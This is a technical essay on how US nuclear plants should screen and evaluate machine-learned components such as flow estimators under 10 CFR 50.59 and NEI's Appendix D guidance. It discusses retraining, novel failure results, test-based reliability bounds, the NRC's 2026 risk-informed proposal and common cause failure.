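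NRC clarifies that a change that lengthens response time will generally be adverse, but it can screen out if the new time stays within a limit specified in the safety analysis report. For example, if the report allows ten minutes for an action and a misleading diagnosis lengthens it from four minutes to seven, the delay might screen out. If the report gives no limit, a human factors evaluation alone can't determine whether the delay is adverse. NEI's customisable-panel example could mislead on this point. Operators needed four touches, which took longer than turning the old switch, but NEI did not count the delay as adverse because they could still act in a "timely and comparable" way.

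### Screen everything in, or judge each component?

A plant could be stricter than NEI's guidance requires and screen in every learned component that touches a design function. NRC's *Comments on NEI 96-07, Appendix D, Draft Rev. 0, Dated 4/4/16* (2016) records a similar proposal for digital equipment in general, under which a change would screen in unless engineers had a documented basis for ruling out common cause failure. The alternative is to follow Appendix D as written and judge each component on its engineering evidence.

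One reason to screen each component individually is that evaluations take engineers' time, and a plant that evaluates twenty harmless displays has less time for the one controller that could cause a transient. Requiring an evaluation for every component would also remove one incentive for suppliers to build simpler ones, because using fewer inputs or a narrower operating range wouldn't help a component screen out. Components that screen out are still checked, since they must meet the plant's design and testing requirements.

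Screening out a learned component may save less work than it appears to. To do it properly, engineers need evidence about the component's design, development and operating history, which is much the same evidence they need for the qualitative assessment in the evaluation. Once they have collected it, the evaluation is mostly additional analysis and writing.

Mistakes also cost time. Let *c* be the extra work of evaluating a component that could have screened out, and *L* the work of dealing with one that screened out wrongly. If a share *p* of screen-outs is wrong, screening everything in takes less work when

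*p > c / L*

With illustrative values of 100 hours for *c* and 4,000 hours for *L*, the threshold is 2.5 percent, or one wrong decision in 40. Nobody has measured *p* for learned components. The inconsistencies that NRC inspectors found under the 2002 guidance make it hard to assume that the error rate for screening is negligible, though they don't give a figure for it.

An evaluation also gives the NRC a record of the change. The rule requires licensees to send the NRC a summary of their evaluations at least every two years, but they don't have to report changes that screened out. If twenty plants each screened out the same learned sensor, the NRC might find out only through an inspection or an event.

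Monitoring tools are the hardest case for both policies. Suppose a plant adds a learned vibration monitor to a pump whose condition technicians already check every month. Engineers screen it out because the monthly checks continue. Over the next two years the monitor performs well, and the technicians begin to rush the checks or do them late. Nobody has altered the equipment or a written procedure, so nothing prompts a new screen. But the monitor now does part of the technicians' job, and if it labels a worn bearing "normal", they may miss the wear.

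Screening the monitor in at the start would not prevent this drift, because engineers would do the evaluation before anyone relied on the tool. The evaluation might prompt them to write down which checks must continue. A plant that screens the monitor out can also write down those checks, and should set a date to review how people are using the tool. If technicians have stopped checking its results against their own measurements, the original reasons for screening it out no longer hold.

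For now, the stricter policy makes sense for learned components whose output goes to a controller, affects the calibration of a protection system, or informs an action that the safety analysis report expects of operators. Few of these components could screen out under Appendix D anyway, so the plant loses little by not trying to screen them out. Judging case by case is reasonable for advisory tools that leave the existing instruments and checks in place, provided plant staff later verify that people still use those instruments and checks.

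### Retraining is another change

Retraining a plant's estimator after refuelling changes the learned function, even though the hardware, code and screen layout may all stay the same. NEI cautions that a new digital device may not be equivalent to the digital device it replaces, because behaviour, response times and failure modes can differ. It does not treat software replacement as adverse by default, but expects engineers to apply the digital guidance whenever the new version is not equivalent. Retraining fits this description well, since even a new random seed changed how many accidents the model of Jeong and colleagues predicted badly.

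Each retrained version therefore needs its own screen, with tests in the same plant states as the previous version. A lower average error is not enough to show equivalence, since the new version may still be worse when, for example, a pump is out of service.

Engineers should compare each version of the estimator with fixed limits as well as with its predecessor. Five retrainings that each lower the flow estimate by 0.1 percent could each look harmless but together lower it by 0.5 percent. The plant can avoid this by setting an error limit for each plant state when it first installs the estimator. Engineers already handle refuelling in a similar way, by checking each new core against limits set in advance.

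The first review could also cover a retraining procedure that specifies the network's design, the sources of data, the required tests and the error limits. Later screenings could then be short if the new version stayed within those terms. A new input, a wider power range or a failed test would need a fuller review.

This approach doesn't work for a component that keeps learning while in service. Its parameters might change every hour, and the plant would be running a version nobody had screened. Freezing the parameters between reviews solves that problem, but the estimator then adapts more slowly.

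Changes elsewhere in the plant can make a frozen estimator less accurate, so the engineers who screen a new feedwater pump need to know that the estimator uses the pump's speed. They could look this up if the plant's design records listed the estimator's inputs.

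## When a failure mode is new: the test of a different result

If a learned flow estimator screens in, it goes on to the evaluation. Two of the evaluation's eight questions concern novelty, namely whether the change could create an accident of a different type from those in the safety analysis report, and whether it could create a malfunction with a different result from those in the report.

### Four senses of "new"

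An engineer who calls a failure mode "new" could mean any of four things.

| What is new | Example | Enough to require NRC approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Flow reads low because the training data left out a plant state | No |
| The mode | A screen labels a worn bearing "normal", which a panel of meters can't do | No |
| The result | Feedwater valves open too far, and the fuel comes closer to overheating than the plant's limit allows | Yes |
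| The type of accident | Feedwater stops while the turbine's steam valves open fully | Yes |

NEI's general guide to the rule tells engineers to focus on the result of a malfunction "rather than the cause or type". If a feedwater valve opens too far, the steam generator fills in the same way whether a circuit board failed or a neural network extrapolated. A plant's first neural network therefore adds a new cause of wrong readings, but those readings may not produce a new result.

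Engineers still need to know the failure modes, because they can't work out the results without them. NEI expects engineers to identify the modes that a change could create, for example by combining functions, adding interactions between systems or changing a response time.

Both questions cover only events as likely as those already in the report, so engineers who can show that a failure is unlikely enough don't have to compare results.

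### Accidents of a different type

Under this rule, "accident" includes expected upsets such as a turbine trip as well as rare events such as a broken pipe. NRC guidance sorts accidents into types by their effect on the plant, such as raising the pressure in the reactor coolant system. For each type, the safety analysis report covers only the cases that come closest to a limit. A possible break in a new small pipe is therefore not a new type of accident if the report already covers a break in a larger pipe in the same area.

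Under NEI's practical test, the event is a different type of accident if engineers need a new accident analysis to account for it, rather than a revision of an existing one.

In NEI's Example 4-15, a plant has two analogue control systems for feedwater and one for the valves that admit steam to the turbine. It replaces all three with a single digital system, and its engineers can't show that a failure of that system is sufficiently unlikely. The safety analysis report already covers four events separately: loss of feedwater, excess feedwater, a turbine trip (the steam valves close) and excess steam demand (they open fully). But the new system could cause a feedwater event and a turbine event at the same time.

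| | Steam valves close | Steam valves open fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedwater stops** | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| **Feedwater rises to its maximum** | Not analysed | Not analysed |

Each combination needs a new accident analysis, so the change creates the possibility of an accident of a different type. A reviewer who checked the valves one at a time would miss this, because no valve does anything it could not do before.

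A plant could have the same problem even if its controllers were separate. If a learned model estimated steam flow for both the feedwater controller and the turbine controller, one wrong estimate could disturb both systems.

Combining systems doesn't always lead to a new result. In Example 4-21, which NEI discusses under the malfunction question, a plant puts two control systems into one digital controller. One system operates the four bypass valves that send steam past the turbine, and the other controls pressure in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor coolant under pressure. A software failure could open all four valves and disable pressure control at the same time. But in the existing analysis of four open bypass valves, the pressuriser empties whether or not its control system works, so losing that system doesn't change the result.

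### Comparing the results of malfunctions

To decide whether a malfunction has a different result, NEI's engineers work through six steps.

The engineers begin by listing every function that the change affects, directly or indirectly. If the safety analysis report doesn't mention an affected component, such as a flow sensor, they consider the system that the component belongs to or supports.

Next they identify the design functions. If there are none, the comparison ends, because NEI defines a malfunction as a failure to perform a design function. They then separate the design bases functions from the other design functions. Design bases functions are those that regulations or the licence require or that the safety analyses credit. Pressuriser control supports a design bases function but is not one itself, and feedwater control counts as a design function only because its loss would start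 a transient.

One learned component can serve more than one kind of function. A flow estimate that goes to both the feedwater controller and the heat balance can start a transient through the controller. It also supports the safety analyses, which assume that operators know the reactor's power. NEI has engineers consider each function separately.

The engineers then decide whether they need a new FMEA. They don't need one if the effect on a design bases function is obvious, but in Example 4-20 it isn't. A plant installs identical software in two chillers that cool the control room and a neighbouring room full of protection system equipment, which must stay at or below 120°F (49°C). The engineers write a new FMEA to find out what would happen if the software stopped both chillers. They conclude that operators following plant procedures, including a new one for restarting the controls, would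 restart at least one chiller well before the room got too hot.

The fourth step is to ask whether the plant still performs each design bases function. In the chiller example it does, so the protection system does not malfunction and there is no result to compare. Feedwater control involves no design bases function, so engineers reviewing a feedwater controller skip this question and the one about a new FMEA.

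If a function is lost, or if its loss could start a transient, the engineers identify the related malfunctions that the safety analysis report already evaluates. For a feedwater controller, these are loss of feedwater and excess feedwater.

The last step is the comparison itself. NEI reworded it in May 2020, and the NRC's guidance quotes the final version. For functions connected with the safety analyses, the change must meet two conditions:

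1. The basic assumptions of the earlier evaluations still hold. The NRC takes these to be assumptions that equipment will perform the functions credited to it, including the assumption that a single failure does not disable every redundant channel.
2. The existing safety analysis still bounds the result. Engineers can show this by revising the analysis and checking that it meets every applicable acceptance criterion, meaning a limit that the plant has committed to in its safety analysis report.

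A change that fails either condition needs a licence amendment. NEI's examples show how the two conditions work.

| What a software failure could do | Different result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close all four feedwater valves, when an analogue failure could close only one | No | The analysis already assumed that all four close |
| Open all four feedwater valves, when the analysis assumed only one | No | The revised analysis still meets its limit |
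| Disable redundant channels of the reactor protection system | Yes | A single failure no longer leaves a working channel |
| Disable the voltage regulators on both emergency diesel generators | Yes | The analyses assume that one generator still works |
| Keep the relief valves shut while the reactor is cold and full of water | Yes | Nothing else relieves the pressure |

The case of the four open valves, Example 4-18, has numbers. The limit applies to the departure from nucleate boiling ratio:

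*DNBR = (heat flux at which steam would blanket the fuel) / (actual heat flux)*

A lower ratio means the fuel is closer to overheating, and the plant must keep the ratio at or above 1.30. The original analysis, with one valve open, gave a minimum of 1.42. The revised analysis, with four open, gives 1.33. The failure uses up three quarters of the margin (0.09 of 0.12), but NEI does not count the result as different because 1.33 is still above the limit.

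This treatment helps with learned components because engineers can calculate the plant's response to an assumed worst output without knowing its cause, though they still have to pick the right worst output.

### The argument that anomalous outputs are never new

A supplier could use the same guidance to argue that no anomalous output ever needs the NRC's approval on grounds of novelty:

1. A malfunction is the loss of a design function.
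2. Only the result of a malfunction matters.
3. Every wrong output ends in a result that the safety analysis report already covers.

If all three statements are true, a learned component can add new causes and modes, but no new results.

The statement about design functions follows from NEI's definition. That definition is broad because a design function includes the conditions under which equipment must perform it, such as response time. A late or slightly inaccurate estimate can therefore be a malfunction even if the component is still running.

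The result is almost all that matters, but in the diesel generator example, NEI's engineers find a different result without calculating what happens to the reactor. One software defect could disable both generators, and the analyses assume that one survives, so the shared cause makes the result different by removing redundancy. A change that made a protection system rely on redundant learned sensors could fail the comparison in the same way if all the sensors had the same gap in their training data.

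The claim that could fail is that every wrong output leads to a result that has already been analysed. It is most convincing for a component that controls a single valve, because the valve can't move beyond fully open or fully closed, and the report may already cover both. Four kinds of anomalous output are harder to fit into the existing analyses.

A small failure may never reach a trip limit, while a large one, which analysts often study because they expect it to be the worst, usually trips the reactor quickly. A heat balance estimate that is 1 percent low can leave the reactor at about 101 percent power for weeks without starting an accident, so the error won't appear in the report's list of accidents. But it changes the starting point of any accident that happens during those weeks. If the analyses assume that the reactor starts at no more than 100.5 percent power, they no longer cover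 the plant as it is running.

Engineers can detect this in NEI's last step, because they must include the effect on the initial conditions that the analyses assume. A supplier could reply that an old flow meter can also drift low and that the analyses already allow for measurement error. That is a good answer if the estimator's error stays within that allowance in every plant state where the plant uses it, which only tests in those states can show.

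In NEI's feedwater examples, a software failure moves all four valves the same way. Four learned estimators could produce contradictory outputs, even with identical parameters, because each one receives readings from its own loop. One estimate could be too low while another is too high.

If each valve can be too far closed, correct or too far open, four valves have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. In 50 of these, at least one valve is too far open while another is too far closed. If the loops are interchangeable, the 50 reduce to six distinct cases, such as one valve too far open and three too far closed. Total feedwater flow could look almost normal in some of these cases, but the loops would return water to the reactor at different temperatures, and one side of the core could produce more power than the other.

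An analysis with all the valves open or all of them closed doesn't automatically cover these six cases. An analysis with one valve open and the others working normally covers part of the problem. Engineers may well find that all six cases stay within the plant's limits. But they have to calculate them, which is feasible for so few, or explain why the cases already analyzed are more severe.

**Simultaneous events.** The feedwater flow estimator that learned to rely on electrical output could produce one of the combinations in Example 4-15 without any shared controller. When the turbine trips, the estimator shows a large drop in flow, and the controller opens the valves to compensate. Unless the level correction or an automatic shut-off intervenes, the plant then has a turbine trip and excess feedwater at the same time.

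Analysts usually combine an initiating event with one independent failure elsewhere. The turbine trip causes the estimator's error, so the error is not independent. Analysts would have to treat it as part of the event and then assume a further failure.

The chillers in Example 4-20 pass because operators notice the problem and restart one in time. Suppose the plant later adds a learned model that estimates room temperatures, and its display shows 75°F when the protection equipment is at 110°F. If the operators trust the display, they may not restart a chiller before the room reaches 120°F. The display doesn't control any equipment, but the conclusion that the protection system keeps working depended on operators noticing the problem.

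The existing analysis may cover an operator who responds late but within the time it allows. It is less likely to cover one who takes a wrong action, such as stopping a pump the plant needs.

The general argument therefore fails, although part of it is sound. An output is not new merely because a neural network produced it, and engineers don't need to explain an error whose worst effect is already in the report. But they still need to name the analysis that covers each failure mode on their list.

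### When there is no earlier analysis

Sometimes the report contains no relevant safety analysis. NEI and the NRC argued from 2018 to 2020 about what engineers should conclude in that case.

NEI sent the NRC a version of Appendix D in July 2018, and NRC staff returned 85 comments. In May 2019 the NRC published draft guidance that would have endorsed a later version, except for its method of comparing results. In NEI's method, engineers compared the result of a malfunction with the plant's safety analyses. If no safety analysis covered the equipment, they could conclude that there was no different result.

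The NRC rejected this reasoning in its draft. The rule refers to results "previously evaluated in the final safety analysis report". The NRC took this to mean the whole report, so engineers could not satisfy the rule by pointing out that no earlier safety analysis existed.

In one of NEI's examples, a plant replaces its area radiation monitors, which warn of high radiation in rooms and hallways, with digital ones that all run the same software. One defect could disable them all, but no safety analysis relies on them. A member of the public objected that the plant could install the monitors without showing that failure was unlikely, only because the safety analysis did not mention them. In draft responses to public comments, NRC (2020) agreed that Appendix D was wrong to the extent that it treated a different result as possible only where a safety analysis existed.

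NEI defended its approach in the same round of comments, arguing that "different result" reasonably means a different safety analysis result and that the NRC had not said which other results engineers should examine. Some plants' reports are much more detailed than others, so if every statement in a report counted, two plants making the same change could reach different answers. The NRC had tried to fix that problem when it revised the rule in 1999.

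The NRC and NEI disagreed less than their documents suggested. In June 2019 they worked through seven examples together, four from NEI and three from the NRC, and agreed on all but one. According to the NRC's transcript of the May 2020 advisory committee meeting, agency staff had thought that "safety analysis" meant only the accident analyses. NEI explained that it meant any safety analysis in the report. The NRC concluded that its draft wording could make plants apply for amendments they did not need.

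NEI submitted its final revision on 13 May 2020. The last two steps now refer to malfunctions previously evaluated in the safety analysis report, rather than limiting the comparison to safety analyses. If a function exists only because a regulation or the licence requires it, engineers look for any existing evaluation of it and check that the new result still meets the requirement. NEI also rewrote the radiation monitor example. An earlier version had ended by noting that the monitors' reliability belonged under the question about likelihood, and the NRC feared readers would conclude that common cause failure could not produce a different result. After these changes, the NRC withdrew its objection.

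The NRC also made a concession. Its older guidance did not mention acceptance criteria in this comparison, so a failure that opened four valves instead of one could have counted as a different result even if the fuel stayed within its limit. Eric Benner, the NRC division director, told the committee that plants no longer needed approval for some changes that would have required it under past guidance. Philip McKenna, an NRC branch chief, said that this reasoning was not specific to digital equipment.

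Committee member Jose March-Leuba objected that the NRC would never see the calculations. A plant whose new design failed an acceptance criterion would revise it until it passed, and a plant whose design passed would not have to apply. The agency would rely on what he called a "hidden safety analysis". Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, saw nothing wrong with a plant changing its design to meet the limits. McKenna pointed out that inspectors at each site check a sample of changes and that a team inspects changes of this kind every three years.

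March-Leuba's objection is stronger for learned components than for the valves in NEI's example. An inspector can see that the worst case for four valves is all four being open. For four estimators that might disagree, the inspector has to check the choice of worst case as well as the calculation, and needs the test results to do so.

The settlement still stands. NRC revised its guidance in 2021 to add a clarification about screening. ANS describes two amendments to 10 CFR 50.59 in the 2026 proposal, and neither would change the test of a different result.

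Some learned components do jobs that no equipment in the plant did before. A safety analysis report written decades ago won't discuss a screen that diagnoses pump faults, for example, but engineers can't treat that omission as proof that a wrong diagnosis has no different result. They have to compare the outcome of a wrong diagnosis with whatever the report contains about the design functions they linked to the diagnosis during screening.

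Engineers also can't choose their own acceptance criteria. The NRC requires the criteria to come from the plant's safety analysis report or documents it references, not from NRC regulations. If engineers can't clearly identify which criteria apply, they can't use them to show that the result is the same. They could still compare the types and results of failures, as the older guidance describes, but if the report has nothing comparable, the plant should apply for a license amendment.

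## How likely an anomalous output is, and what can be shown

Depending on how likely engineers judge a software failure to be, the plant may have to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment, or the engineers may leave the failure out of the comparison of results.

### "As likely as" and "sufficiently low"

A malfunction counts under the different-result test only if it is as likely as those already assumed in the safety analysis report, such as a single failed transmitter. NEI defines the likelihood of a software failure as "sufficiently low" if it is much lower than that of those single failures and comparable to that of common cause failures the report doesn't cover, such as design flaws, maintenance errors and calibration errors.

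NEI warns that the two thresholds are not interchangeable. If a flow transmitter failed once in 20 years and a learned estimator gave a badly wrong output once in 40 years, the estimator's failure rate would be half the transmitter's. That is not "much lower", so the engineers would still have to compare the result. Once in 2,000 years would probably be low enough. NEI's definition gives no number, so engineers and inspectors could disagree about rates in between.

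The pump-out error is exactly as likely as a pump outage. If the plant loses a feedwater pump every two years, the error is ten times as frequent as the transmitter failure, and an engineer who knew about it could not call it unlikely. The argument about likelihood is therefore mostly about undiscovered errors.

### The qualitative assessment

Engineers can rarely measure how often software will fail, so NEI's qualitative assessment is based on three factors: the design attributes of the changed equipment, the quality of the design process, and operating experience with the software and hardware. The outcome is either "sufficiently low" or "not sufficiently low". Engineers can use this single outcome in answering four of the evaluation's eight questions: the two about likelihood and the two about novelty.

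A neural network's internal design gives engineers little evidence about how likely a failure is, but the equipment around it can provide more. If a simple switch disconnects the estimator whenever a pump stops, the likelihood of a wrong estimate reaching the controller while the pump is stopped depends on the switch's reliability, which engineers can assess with their usual methods.

Process quality is a reasonable guide for ordinary software, because careful specification and review remove defects. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that civil aviation guidelines also rely on it. They deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Process is a weaker guide to how a learned component will perform. Jeong and colleagues, for example, ran the same training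 process four times, and the resulting models differed in how many accidents they forecast badly.

Operating experience is the weakest of the three, and it has to be accumulated again from zero after retraining. Years of trouble-free service from the same processor provide some evidence about the hardware but none about the new parameters.

NEI lets thorough testing make up for missing experience only if an analysis also shows that the design accounts for the untested states. For a neural network, the most convincing design is probably one that doesn't use the network in those states.

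NEI advises against using a qualitative assessment to support replacing either protection system or changing its internal logic, which includes voting between channels and signal processing. A neural network that removed noise from a neutron flux signal inside a protection channel would be signal processing, so under this advice the plant could not use a qualitative assessment to argue that a common software failure is unlikely.

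### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials that represent the conditions of use, and the component passes all of them. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of that happening is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Failures during the test raise the limit.

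| Failures in the test | Upper limit on *p* | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

If the developers retrain the model after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

It is much harder to find 30,000 independent cases in which someone knows the true flow than to run a small network 30,000 times, which takes seconds. Plant records contain far fewer such cases than their length suggests.

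Two years of one-minute records hold 1,051,200 readings. Dividing 3 by that number gives a limit of about 1 in 350,000, which looks excellent. But at steady power each reading is nearly a copy of the one before. If successive results have a correlation of *ρ*, a rough guide to the number of independent readings is

*n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)*

With *ρ* = 0.999, the million readings are worth about 526, and the limit becomes about 1 in 175, which is 2,000 times weaker.

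The records are even weaker evidence for rare states. A pump outage that lasts 17 hours produces 1,020 readings, but they all come from one outage, at one power level, with one particular pump stopped. If the estimator was right throughout and testers count the outage as a single trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the probability of failure in later outages. Five such outages, all without a failure, would lower the limit to 45 percent.

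### Tests that don't match the plant

A test with enough independent trials can still understate the failure probability if the trials come from the wrong mixture of plant states. Suppose testers run 30,000 independent trials, all at full power with every pump running, see no failures, and report an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. But suppose the plant has a pump out of service 0.1 percent of the time, and the estimator is always wrong then. Its failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the reported limit. A random sample of 30,000 cases from actual operation would have included about 30 with a pump out, so the testers would have seen the failures.

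Testers can also run separate trials in each state and combine the limits. If state *k* takes up a share *wₖ* of operating time and its own limit is *uₖ*, then

*p ≤ Σ wₖ uₖ*

With 300 failure-free trials in the pump-out state, the limit for that state is 1 percent, and it adds only 1 in 100,000 to the combined limit. Random sampling would need about 300,000 trials to include that many pump-out cases. The combined limit is slightly less certain than the limits for individual states, because any one of them could be wrong. Testing each state separately is by far the most efficient way to test a flow estimator, but it covers only the states that somebody listed. Most of the pump-out trials would have to come from a simulator, so the limit also depends on how well the simulator represents the plant.

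Valiaveedu proposes a similar scheme for including neural networks in probabilistic risk assessments. He divides an input such as temperature into ranges and gives each range its own failure probability, expressed as a beta distribution, which is a curve over all the possible values of that probability. The curve has two parameters, *α* and *β*. A common choice is to set *α* to the number of failures plus one and *β* to the number of successes plus one. The average of the distribution is *α/(α + β)*.

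The flow estimator could have the following entries, with invented numbers.

| Plant state | Share of time | Trials, all passed | Average failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, all pumps running | 97% | 30,000 | About 1 in 30,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reduced power, all pumps running | 2.9% | 3,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One pump out | 0.1% | 20 | 1 in 22 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

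The pump-out state takes up a thousandth of the time but contributes more than half of the total, only because the testers ran so few trials there. Another 200 passes would cut its contribution to a tenth. The table is therefore a better guide to where to test next than to the true failure probability. A state with no trials at all gets an average of one half, which comes entirely from the one success and one failure added to the counts.

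Valiaveedu notes that developers can collect software results in bulk, and thinks these could be more informative to engineers than reliability studies of physical components. He would also choose test conditions based on sensor reliability. For example, if a temperature sensor often drifts, the trials should include drifted readings. Both suggestions are sensible, but averaging results over a range of conditions can still conceal errors in a small part of it. An estimator that fails only when pump B is out and the turbine bypass is open would look fairly good in a row that averages over every pump outage.

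### Estimating reliability from development and data

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada have jointly said that no method yet quantifies the failure probability of an AI component, but researchers have tried several approaches.

Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe BAHAMAS, a method that estimates the probability of a software failure from human errors in development. Analysts choose a failure, list the development tasks in each phase of the project, estimate the probability of human error in each task, and rate the quality of the reviews. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these into a probability for the failure. This could work for part of a learned component, because some faults come from human errors such as leaving pump outages out of a data request. But a learned component can also have a weak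 spot when everyone did their job properly, and the analysts would have no task to assign it to.

The same researchers have a separate reliability analysis for control systems that contain machine learning. It rates each prediction by how well the training data cover the area around its input, with nearby examples counting for more than distant ones. They applied it to a machine learning model that estimates fuel temperature in a control system for EBR-II, the Idaho test reactor, using cases in which the coolant pumps slowed or a temperature sensor drifted.

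Such a rating varies with the state of the plant, which is an advantage over a single failure rate. To turn it into a yearly likelihood, engineers would also need to know how often the plant enters poorly covered states. Coverage is only a proxy for accuracy, since the network tested by Chen and colleagues was often right outside its training range. Shorthill and colleagues describe their analyses as public demonstrations of method, based on limited design and testing information, so a plant could not use a failure probability from them as its own.

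### From a safety target to a number of test images

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, instead starts from the whole system's safety target and asks how accurate a learned component must be for the system to meet it. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign.

1. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
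2. The network examines 12 images during an approach. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it takes 7 misses to lose the sign.
3. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing it is

*Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12*

4. A *p* of 0.124 uses up the whole allowance. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a chance of about 5 in 100,000.
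5. To check the miss rate, he wants the measured value to be within *ε* = 0.012 of the true one, with a chance of at most *δ* = 0.001 that it isn't. The number of test images is then

*η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of 26,393 independent images. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, so Pai calls the number pessimistic and notes that other methods could need fewer.

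A network that is right only 90 percent of the time thus becomes part of a component that is right 99.995 percent of the time. Almost all of that improvement depends on the network's errors on the 12 images being independent, and Pai concedes that they aren't. The images come from one camera moving towards one sign, so consecutive images are nearly alike.

If all 12 images were identical, the network would miss the sign in all of them or none, and the chance of missing it would be 10 percent, 500 times the allowance. More realistically, suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The component then misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the allowance, although the average miss rate per image has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A test that measured only the average would barely detect the change.

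### Can a systematic error be treated as random?

Khlaaf objects to assessing systematic errors with methods designed for random hardware faults. Pai does it anyway, and gives his reasons.

He places the randomness in the inputs. The network either fails on a given input *x* or doesn't, but inputs turn up with certain frequencies, so the failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs on which it fails:

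*P(failure) = Σ 1(x) P(x)*

Here *1(x)* is 1 if the network is wrong on *x* and 0 if it is right. For a flow estimator that is wrong only when a pump is out, the definition gives 0.1 percent, the share of time with a pump out.

Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. He concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum that will do. I find no support for this in his own example of the faded sign, which shows that clustered errors can do more harm than random ones with nearly the same average.

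His last reason is more persuasive. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that developers must verify the component with realistic, correlated data. They could do that by testing the top requirement directly. To show a miss rate below 2 in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign, with no failures. A sign that is always missed would then count as a failed approach instead of being hidden in an average.

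The objection to random models is stronger when conditions change. In a month with a pump out of service, the flow estimator's failure probability is 100 percent, not 0.1 percent. This probability depends as much on how the plant is operated as on the estimator, and Pai accepts that it stays constant only while the mix of inputs is stable.

A failure probability for a learned component is meaningful only when stated with the mix of plant states used to estimate it. Engineers can then reasonably use the number to set accuracy requirements and decide where to test. However, it only weakly supports a claim that undiscovered errors are "much less likely" than single failures, because the plant states most likely to contain such errors are the ones missing from the mix.

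### The NRC's proposal on risk results

In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting licensees use probabilistic risk assessment to answer two of the eight questions, the ones about accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. Under the proposed paragraph, 10 CFR 50.59(e), a licensee could show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in either by calculating how the change affects the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

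Under the proposal, the risk model must fully cover the change, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application. The change must also preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

For a component whose failure probability is in dispute, the main attraction is that engineers may not need to settle the dispute. The increase in core damage frequency from the pump-out error is roughly

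*ΔCDF = (pump outages per year) × (chance that the estimator fails) × (chance of core damage after the resulting transient)*

Suppose the plant has one pump outage a year, and the risk model gives a one-in-a-million chance of core damage after a feedwater transient. The added risk of core damage is 1 in 100 million per year if the estimator fails in 1 outage out of 100, as the supplier might claim, and 1 in a million per year if it fails every time, as a sceptic might say. If even the sceptic's figure is small enough, the plant can use it.

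The proposed alternative could also allow a component that is often wrong. On the sceptic's assumption, a plant that now has one feedwater transient in ten years would have about eleven. Engineers could hardly call that a minimal increase under the present question about accident frequency, but they might under the proposed alternative if the plant copes with such transients so well that the core damage frequency barely changes. The conditions on margins and defence in depth would not necessarily prevent this, because a feedwater transient can leave both intact.

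The two questions about novelty would not change. If an anomalous output might have a different result, engineers would still have to judge whether it is as likely as the malfunctions in the safety analysis report, and they could not infer that from a low core damage frequency. The condition on the risk model could also be an obstacle, because many plants would have to add digital failures to their models before those models fully covered a learned estimator.

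The package's other change to 10 CFR 50.59 concerns calculation methods. It could matter for a machine-learning model that replaces an accident analysis code, but it would not help a plant justify a flow estimator that sends its output to a controller.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and the comment period closed on 31 August, according to ANS. It still appears to be pending, since in October the NRC described a different rule as the "first major change" to its reactor regulations since the executive order that led to both. That rule covers reusing test data from government reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. FedScoop also reports unusually high staff losses at the agency, and one commissioner told Congress in May that the most experienced people were leaving. Less experienced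 inspectors may find it harder to challenge a licensee's failure probability.

If the NRC adopts the new paragraph, its use will be voluntary, and licensees can keep using qualitative assessments for all four questions those assessments now cover.

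## Whether redundancy, monitors and operators would catch it

Engineers who can't show that an anomalous output is unlikely may instead argue that a safeguard would catch it, such as a second channel, an automatic check, a backup controller, the protection system or an operator. A review should credit each safeguard only for the wrong outputs it could stop.

### Channels that fail together

Suppose two redundant channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the plant is safe as long as one of them works. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But some failures may have a cause that affects both channels. If those make up a share *β* of each channel's failures, and *p* is the failure probability of one channel, the chance of losing both is

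*P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding channels hardly helps if some failures hit all of them at once. When any two of four channels can trip the reactor, at least three must fail to block the trip. That happens about 4 times in a billion demands if the channels fail independently, but again about once in 10,000 demands if a tenth of failures hit all four.

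Commercial plants have too little experience with learned components to estimate *β*. Even for ordinary digital equipment, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) describes common cause failure as particularly hard to assess.

According to Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), a common cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. Learned channels can be coupled through their training data, architecture or input signals.

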